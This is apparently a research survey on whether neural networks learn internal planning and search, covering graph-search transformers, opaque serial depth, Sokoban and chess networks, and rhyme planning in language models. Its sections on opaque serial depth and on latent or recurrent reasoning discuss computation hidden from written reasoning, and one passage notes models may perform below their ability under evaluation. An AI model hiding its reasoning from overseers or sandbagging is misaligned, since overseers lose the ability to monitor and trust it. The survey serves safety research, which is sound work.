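When eight-layer networks were trained 14 times for each graph size, the share of runs that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks bigger didn't reliably help. Letting them write out a step-by-step search made the task easier, and three layers were enough at every size tested, but larger graphs still took more training.

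### What a network could do and what training finds

The number of layers doesn't explain these failures. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that, for any k of at least 3, some transformer with k layers can check before each move whether the goal lies within

$$L = 1+2^{\,k-3}$$

steps. Eight layers allow 33 steps and twelve allow 513. The proof constructs the weights by hand, in a network whose width grows with the number of vertices. It shows that such a network exists, not that training would find it. Their separate proof about training covers a two-layer network that searches by moving and backtracking, with the first layer fixed in advance and specially designed examples.

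In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested what models learn when training gives them no help with the intermediate steps. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. Given the end of one branch, the model had to name the first vertex on that branch. With three branches of five vertices each, for example, nothing near the center distinguishes the right branch, so the model has to trace the connections along the whole branch. Each model was trained on a single branch length and learned only from its final answer.

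A small eight-layer transformer found the strategy when branches were three steps long but failed at four. Adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps. With its written reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt but not fine-tune, reached five steps without examples and seven with them. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. The study doesn't cover the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

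When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out its backward trace, it solved 20-step graphs, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. Models that had learned a shorter hidden trace could also extend it to as many as eight steps, while models trained directly at that length only guessed at random. The models could carry out deeper searches than they could learn through direct training. A network that traces four links out of five correctly gets no more credit than one that guesses, so training can't build up the full trace through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues had raised this reachability problem, and Xu and colleagues measured a threshold for it.

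Saparov and colleagues avoided it by mixing short and long problems, so that the network could learn the short ones first and extend the method to the long ones. Ordinary training data also mix easy and hard problems, which should help, but they contain many of the shortcuts that the balanced set excluded. It is therefore unclear which experiment better predicts what large models learn.

### Opaque serial depth

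These experiments measure one kind of task, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure that depends only on how a system computes. They treat the system as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark some points as interpretable, such as the words a model reads and writes. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations in the longest chain between interpretable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Adding up 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

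Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that does the same computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The researchers calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each model accepts, and wrote a program that calculates looser bounds automatically.

| Model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
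| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 91B | – | 4,096 |

The last row is a hypothetical model that the researchers designed for the comparison. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts run in parallel, so they add weights without adding steps. The model has 91 billion weights, about 11 billion of them active for any token, and its bound is far below that of the 12-billion-weight Gemma model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth.

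The comparison is imperfect because the bound for the mixture-of-experts model assumes a text of 512 tokens. By the hand formula, though, a text that short would lower the 12B model's bound by only 128. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, fewer than the mixture-of-experts model's 28, but its bound is higher, so other design differences must also matter.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) sets a more specific standard for what counts as interpretable. A point in the computation qualifies only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or altered the model to treat that output as another type of data. Ordinary later training doesn't disqualify it, even if the model's written reasoning becomes garbled. Developers can therefore calculate a model's opaque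 serial depth before training it.

Their circuits also allow more powerful operations, so the numbers are lower. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and room for 32,768 tokens, so its estimated depth is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976 steps. A detailed calculation by Sheffield and colleagues gives 1,954. Doubling the length of the text adds only 26 steps, while one more layer adds 76, which is why depth closely follows the number of layers in the open models they examined.

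Depth has also grown slowly. In open models it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many active weights. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it in the usual way between model size and data, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

Neither measure counts how many moves ahead a network looks. Most of the 1,954 steps in Gemma 3 1B add up long lists of numbers, and in the graph networks one round of merging took a whole layer. Some chains can't contribute to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scores unusually high because each layer repeats a normalization procedure many times on 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. A high bound therefore doesn't show that a network uses long hidden chains, though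 a low one rules them out.

The same reasoning applies to filler tokens, such as a row of dots before an answer. In a standard transformer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Results from higher layers get back to the first layer only through the tokens the model writes. Dots give the model more positions to compute in parallel, which could help it track more branches of a search, but they carry no results back to the first layer, so they hardly lengthen the chain of sequential steps.

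Directly measuring what models can do without writing out intermediate steps would come closer to the real concern. Sheffield and colleagues consider this worthwhile but hard to standardize, because a model may perform below its ability, and heavy fine-tuning to bring out its best performance may teach it something new.

### Architectures that raise the limit

Several designs allow longer hidden chains. The table shows how many layers the longest chain can pass through in a 30-layer network that handles 1,000 tokens, based on the growth rates in the two papers on opaque depth.

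| Design | How the chain grows | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | layers | 30 |
| Looped transformer, four repeats | layers × repeats | 120 |
| Recurrent layers | layers + tokens | about 1,030 |
| Latent reasoning | layers × hidden reasoning steps | 30,000 |
| Stored activations that later runs reuse | total chain of runs | no fixed limit |

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and the recurrent network trained on Sokoban repeats its layers before each move. Carrying an internal state from token to token doesn't always create a long chain of sequential steps, because some recurrent calculations, including Mamba's, have an equivalent parallel form. Sheffield and colleagues rate Mamba only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

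Latent reasoning makes a larger difference. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer after each reasoning step instead of writing a word. A thousand such steps make the hidden chain a thousand times as long as one forward pass.

The *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) still generates words, but it feeds its final internal state back in with each one, so hidden computation can continue through the layers again at every token. Models with a billion weights performed about as well as standard ones trained on 1.5 times as much text, with almost no extra computation per generated token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) attributes the benefit of such feedback to giving lower layers access to deeper computation on the preceding token, which standard attention never does.

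It is unclear how much of the extra depth these models use. Training processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so a token's final state isn't ready when the next token needs it. According to *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), training therefore makes several passes over the text, each using the final states from the previous pass, and two or three passes nearly match the result of running the tokens one by one. If so, feedback chains of more than two links barely change the outcome. The models could run far longer hidden chains, but this training apparently hasn't led them to depend on such chains.

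In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a method that keeps part of the model's reasoning out of its written text. Responding to concerns about Astra's architecture, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted in Sheffield and colleagues). That would rule out hidden chains running through thousands of tokens, as in large-scale latent reasoning. It wouldn't rule out looping, since a model that runs 60 layers twice is as deep as one with 120.

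The statement comes from the company itself, and outsiders can't check it without details of both models. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. A doubling since GPT-4's release in 2023 would match the growth they project for standard transformers, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether Astra repeats layers.

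## What has been found inside networks trained on games and puzzles?

Researchers can't tell from playing strength alone whether a network searches, so they look for plans in its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

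Researchers usually look for a plan by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activations, such as "a box will leave this square to the right". The probe might work out the answer itself from a description of the board, without using the network's own calculations, so researchers compare it with a second probe trained on the raw board. It might also pick up information that the network computes but never uses, so they change the activations and check whether the agent's behavior changes to match.

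Evaluation is the hardest condition to test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. An agent that made one plan and kept repairing it would have a plan but would not be searching, so it would not be a mesa-optimizer.

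### A network with no planner built in

Most of this research uses Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In the standard version, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a 10×10 grid and can't pull a box back out of a corner. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. A short formula that solves every level is therefore very unlikely to exist.

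In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a network could learn to plan in Sokoban without a built-in planner. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy directly from rewards and gives the agent no explicit model of the environment to simulate. Their network, called DRC, is recurrent, and its internal state is a grid that matches the board. It computes each square's next values mainly from neighboring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The main version runs its three layers three times before each move. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost a little on every step.

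The researchers compared DRC with other general-purpose networks and with three networks whose designs imitate planning algorithms. The table shows the share of new levels each network solved.

| Network | Planning structure in the design | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers run three times | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | none | 14% | 96% |
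| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | builds a look-ahead tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | works backward from the goal | 12% | 56% |

The designers' planning structures evidently weren't necessary for good results and didn't guarantee them. Recurrence alone wasn't enough either, since the recurrent network without a grid did poorly. Guez and colleagues also varied how DRC used its nine layers of computation. A version with nine different layers, each run once, learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as the original, and it solved more of the harder levels, 94% against 91.5%. A version with a single layer run nine times did worse, but it also had far fewer parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether repetition or size mattered more.

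Guez and colleagues then varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer run once per move. In the regression experiments, larger networks had memorized more, but here the larger network generalized better. It also did about three times as much computation per move, which may have made it easier to carry out a general method. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains easy levels that lead up to the hard ones, and that a network can't memorize the solution to a level it has never solved.

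Two further tests checked whether the network had a general method. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, the main network's performance fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller version. In the second test, trained networks got up to ten extra steps at the start of a level, during which their actions had no effect. DRC networks then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simple recurrent network without a grid gained nothing. Extra time would not help a policy that looks up a stored move for each board, so the gain suggests that the DRC networks keep calculating over many steps.

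Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by behavior, and asked whether any definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Their evidence is consistent with search, but also with heuristics that gradually improve a single plan.

### Plans that predict and cause moves

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each trained a DRC network of the same design and examined its internals with similar probes. They published around the same time, but the teams were not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies. One probe predicted, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if one ever did. Another predicted the agent's movements across the square.

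In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Bush and colleagues used probes that had only 160 parameters and took the activations for a single square as input. These did far better than probes given the raw board. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers.

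Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans cause moves by designing levels with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the activations so that the probe read "never" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction needed to follow it. They ran 200 levels that tested the agent's own route and 200 that tested a box's route, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. When they changed the most responsive layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size to the activations succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

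Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult levels from a standard collection. Changing the box plan at one square changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without getting the box obviously stuck. Interventions using the probe for the agent's own movements succeeded much less often, in 7% and 21% of cases on the same two measures. The network's plans therefore seem to consist mainly of routes for boxes. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

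That recovery suggests that the network evaluates plans in some way, and Bush and colleagues give similar examples. In one, the network planned a route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it reassigned boxes to different targets, or changed its plan after the researchers added or removed walls. These examples were selected, so they are weaker evidence than the interventions.

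The plans appear early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The copies reliably benefited from extra thinking time only once the researchers' probes could read the plans well. This correlation doesn't show that the plans caused the benefit, because many abilities improve together during training. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, most of the benefit from extra time appeared within 70 million steps. After that, the benefit kept growing for a while on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned heuristics for when to take more time.

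### Walking in circles to gain time

Every step in Sokoban lowers the score, so an agent is penalized for using extra steps to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent still sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, and counted 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels. They hypothesized that the agent had learned during training to delay irreversible pushes until its plan was ready.

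Several results support this. Most loops began within the first five steps of a level. On hard levels, the agent's plans were worse than usual at the start of a loop. The researchers scored these plans from 0 to 100 by how well the probe predicted the agent's moves, and on hard levels the score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Giving the agent six free steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of free steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

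They also retrained the network with an extra action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time it spent on the two stayed roughly constant. These networks solved around 60% of levels instead of 70%.

The free steps helped mainly by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the agent could solve only with six free steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. A network trained only on rewards had learned to accept a small penalty in exchange for more computation, which is hard to explain if each move comes from a fixed lookup.

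### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, traces the weights that produce the plans. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, which gives 96 maps of the board, called channels. The researchers inspected all the channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, hold parts of planned routes. For example, high activation on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later moves. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

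Suppose a box is on square A and its target is on square D, three squares to the right, with squares B and C in between. In a simplified form, the algorithm works like this:

1. **Starting.** Filters that read the board raise the "right" channel near the box, at A, and near the target, at C, because a push to the right from C would put the box on the target.
2. **Extending.** Other filters, the plan extension kernels, carry the activation onward one square at a time. The route grows forward from A and backward from C until the two parts meet at B. Weaker filters pass activation from one direction to another, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.
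3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and boxes add negative activation, which keeps routes from running into walls or past the target.
4. **Pruning.** If B is a wall, its negative activation spreads back to A through the same extension filters. The "right" signal at A fades, and a route that begins by going down can replace it.
5. **Choosing.** If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.
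6. **Acting.** A few other channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square and pass it on as the next move.

Bush and colleagues had already suggested that the network searches from both ends at once, based on how the probes' arrows grew. The weights explain this more directly. Unlike the path-doubling transformer, this network extends its routes by only a few squares at a time, so longer routes take more runs through the layers, which would explain why extra time helps.

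The researchers tested the account by erasing what selected channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting those channels recompute their values from the board. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%. The plan is therefore stored mostly in the path channels, but the other channels contribute too, and the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of those.

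The researchers also changed the weights directly in two experiments. In the first, they built a level with two equally good routes for a box and removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. Both routes then stayed active. In the second, they strengthened the extension filters by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The main analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the extension filters and the winner-takes-all mechanism in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

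### Does this count as search?

The researchers have described the network in different ways. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post about the 2024 work, called it a mesa-optimizer and released a copy for others to study. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. A probe failed to find any value attached to each plan, and the network's need for extra time didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The probes showed plans changing over time, but never several plans side by side.

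The 2025 paper answers the last of these points, because the path channels hold rival routes at the same time and a known mechanism chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now claim to have shown that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast this with earlier claims about transformers that solve regression problems from examples in the input, which they don't consider agentic.

The claim is reasonable, because the network does choose among competing candidates, but its scoring is crude. The candidates are stretches of a box's route, not complete solutions, and they compete on individual squares. A route's strength depends partly on whether it leads to a dead end, but also on how soon it connected to the target and on a slight built-in bias toward some directions. The network doesn't compute a total score for each complete plan, so someone using the 2024 definition of search, which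 requires a predicted value for every plan, could still call it a very good iterative heuristic.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) returned to the question of planning in this network, mainly to test AI systems as researchers. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no internet access and no summary of the earlier results. Du and Chung had divided the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered 75.8% of them on average. They were best at finding activations that predict future moves, but they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The study partially replicates the earlier work and adds no new finding about emergent planning. The original paper may also have been in the training data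 of the models behind the agents.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues studied a much larger network that had not been built for this purpose: the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that suggests moves, without the tree search that normally accompanies it. This transformer has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. Those positions probably require more than simple heuristics.

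The researchers made small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept the changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, as in the arithmetic study, to replace the activations for one square with those from the changed position. Apart from the changed square and the square of the immediate move, the most important square was usually the one where the player's following move would land. In layer 10, replacing that square's activations reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

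Leela also has a component in layer 12 that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. It uses attention weights, which determine how much one square draws on another. Setting one of about 1.5 million attention weights to zero cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of more than 4.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could also identify the player's move after the immediate one with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela's analysis gave a single best line.

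These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines. The effects were also stronger in puzzles where the opponent recaptures on the square of the first move, and these made up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead and gives evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. Considering several sequences would bring it closer to search, but the look-ahead behavior varied greatly from one position to another.

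### Solutions that the network discards

Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers in Leela can override a winning move, and they measured how often this happens and tested why. They used a technique that shows which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at a given layer. Among the difficult puzzles, they found 8,648 that an intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The comparable set that Leela solved contained 23,601 puzzles.

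Intermediate layers may find these moves by luck, since they play much more weakly than the full network and prefer aggressive moves, and 87.3% of the discarded solutions involve a sacrifice. To check, the researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and found the same pattern of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. In a subset with clear signs of look-ahead, where the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer, zeroing the single attention weight in layer 12 removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases. Look-ahead thus contributes to many of the discarded solutions, though other calculations may also support them.

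The network replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3% of the puzzles, and its late layers generally gave more weight to safety. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this preference causes the errors by adding a fixed adjustment to the activations in layer 13, which reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed on 129 that it had previously solved. A general preference for safe moves seems to cause much of the error, but it also helps the network in some positions.

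The training objective doesn't explain the errors. The researchers ran the tree search that supplies Leela's training targets on the discarded puzzles, and in 99.4% of them it explored the correct move more than any other. Training would therefore have rewarded the solutions, but these positions probably never came up. The preference for safety presumably helped in the positions that did, and the network also applied it where it was wrong. The researchers don't know exactly how the late layers implement this preference. They saw discarded solutions in several networks but ran their causal tests on only one.

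These results complicate predictions about mesa-optimizers. Finding a search procedure inside a network is not enough to predict the network's moves, because other parts of the network can override the search's result. A network that gives a wrong answer may also still be able to find the right one.

### What these networks leave open

The clearest examples come from networks whose structure matches their task. DRC's internal state has a built-in map of the Sokoban board, and its filters act on neighboring squares, so a route can grow across the network's grid as a box moves across the board. Leela has one token for each square of the chessboard. The recurrent network without a grid solved 25 percentage points fewer Sokoban levels than DRC. In a task with no natural map, such as planning a business trip, training would first have to produce a suitable representation to search over.

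There is limited evidence that a network can learn to plan without its architecture matching the game so closely. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet that played Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that played Mini PacMan, a maze game. But the ResNet, like the DRC agent, processes the board as a grid, and these games all have simple, fixed rules. Bush and colleagues still consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

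Sokoban also combines most of the conditions that should favor search. The levels vary but share the same rules, mistakes can be irreversible, easy levels provide early rewards, and a recurrent network can keep computing from one move to the next. The theory therefore predicts search there, but finding it doesn't show which condition matters. Guez and colleagues varied the architecture and the number of levels, but they measured only performance. Later work on the internals of DRC networks mainly used ones trained on the full set of 900,000 levels. Repeating those analyses on networks trained on 1,000 or 10,000 levels would show whether limited variety produces memorized routes, worse plans or no plans.

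Leela's network was trained to predict the results of a tree search, which encouraged look-ahead more directly than training only on wins and losses would have. The Sokoban agents were not trained on search results, so they are better evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce search. But they are tiny by current standards, with about 1.3 million parameters, and their levels have a playing area of only 8×8 squares.

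## Where does a language model plan and search?

The Sokoban and chess networks took a board position as input and picked a move. A language model writes text one token at a time, and it could search in three places: within a single forward pass, in the reasoning it writes before its answer, or in a program that calls it many times and sorts the results. The place matters because a mesa-optimizer's search has to come from training, but people often write the surrounding program by hand.

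### Rhymes chosen in advance

Pretraining, the first stage of training, scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token, which would seem to favor writing without planning ahead. To write a rhyming couplet, for example, the model could compose a plausible second line and look for a rhyme when it gets to the end.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons in such models usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network whose 30 million units, called features, often match one recognizable concept each, such as a particular word. They traced which features promoted which others, then tested this account by strengthening or suppressing features in Claude itself.

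Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote lines that ended in "habit" instead, with different words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one case, a line about a peaceful night became a line about a green meadow.

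The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether Claude improvised in the others or whether the substitute network missed the relevant features. They report that their method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a definition of planning with two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first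 condition but not the second, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which an internal feature must encode a future word and influence the text before it.

Hanna and Ameisen first used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when needed. In the largest model, internal features for "accountant" became active before it wrote the article and made "an" more likely. When the researchers amplified such features fivefold in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, "an" became much more likely in cases those models had got wrong.

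Couplets require planning further ahead, and the same models did little of it. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Typically, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active partway through the second line, and attention then retrieved the rhyming sound from the first. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models toward a different rhyme by changing the activations at the end of the first line, but the words in between did not clearly lead up to the new rhyme. With steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme as often when completing the original second line as when completing the one they had written under steering.

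Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference at the end of the first line only. In most models, the steered rhyme then appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering. In one example, steering changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "light" is a natural ending even without the first line. The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Without steering, every model filled in the right rhyme more often than chance, and steering gave similar rates for the new rhyme.

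The two results probably differ because the studies used different tests. Maar and colleagues' test can detect a slight tilt in the wording toward the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme during their comparison, which could lead it to that rhyme from either line and hide a small difference. Their automatic rule for finding rhyme features also missed many. Both studies found that planning is stronger in larger models, and Maar and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions also strengthens it.

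A network can contain information about a future word without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes could read the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This clearly changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, in up to 63% of completions. The other models kept drawing on the rhyming word at the end of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect. The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of couplets, but the contrast with the other models is large.

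### One planned word or several plans

A planned word gives the model a target to write toward, but the model can have a target without having compared it with others. A stored arrow in a maze can likewise point to the exit without any comparison of routes. In the "grab it" couplet, Claude had two candidates active at once. For this to count as search under the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues used for Sokoban, Claude would also have to predict how a line ending in each word would turn out and choose the better one. The experiments don't show that it did. Claude may have chosen "rabbit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

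In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for alternatives more directly. They trained small transformers to find a path between two vertices in a graph. Each graph contained two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, and the three shared no intermediate vertices. They compressed the network's activations from before it answered into a small set of codes, then measured how much information these codes carried about the correct path that the network did not take. For paths of four vertices, the codes carried 7.6 times as much information about this path as about the decoy, but for paths of six vertices, they carried only 1.5 times as much. Training the network to predict several tokens at once raised the six-vertex ratio to 1.8 and accuracy on those paths from 60% to 85%, but it didn't help on the four-vertex paths.

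This is the closest evidence that a language-model architecture keeps more than one plan available. It is weaker than the Sokoban evidence because the researchers measured a statistical association and did not change the activations to see whether the answer changed. A network that works out which vertices connect to the goal would carry information about both correct paths even if it never compared them.

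Comparison is easier to see in a model that reasons in several hidden steps. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, decoded such a model's preferred answer to multiple-choice questions after every step. Probability first spread over several options, then concentrated on one. In 32% of cases the model later abandoned that option, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. When they replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, this early exploration shortened by 54%. However, the question supplied the options, and a model could also produce this pattern by gradually gathering evidence for each one, without evaluating any plans.

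### Does predicting people require planning?

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a system that predicts people could reuse its grasp of planning to plan for itself. This is directly relevant to models trained on human text. To predict what a negotiator will write next, for example, it helps to know what the negotiator wants and which offer would achieve it. They suggested that predicting people might even require a process similar to human judgment, including motives. On their account, this applies even to tasks that don't mention people, as long as people produced the data.

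The argument is strongest when predicting well requires solving the problem well. Someone predicting a chess champion's next move can hardly do better than to find strong moves. But solving a problem well doesn't always require search. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues learned to reproduce much of the judgment of a search-based chess engine without using a search tree, and a language model can likewise learn what people tend to choose without repeating their deliberation. It also has less time to deliberate, because it gets one forward pass of limited serial depth per token, while a writer may spend an hour on a sentence.

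Pretraining also gives a model little incentive to plan, because the model predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own earlier output. Hanna and Ameisen use this to explain why planning emerges slowly. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", its loss rises slightly on that one token. The training text then supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake does not make "accountant" any harder to predict. A model that generates its own text has more to gain from planning because it has to continue from its earlier words.

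Measurements on ordinary text agree with this. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict what a model would write several tokens later, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that information about later choices fell to about a fifth within ten tokens in an artificial language with grammar rules, but stayed high in the path-finding task. Language models can evidently learn to look ahead, but most sentences don't require it.

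Human text could teach search in another way, because people also write down their reasoning. Proofs, homework solutions and forum threads contain alternatives, checks and corrections, so a model that predicts them learns to write them too. Later training largely determines whether it does so when it helps.

### Search written out as text

Many language models now write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

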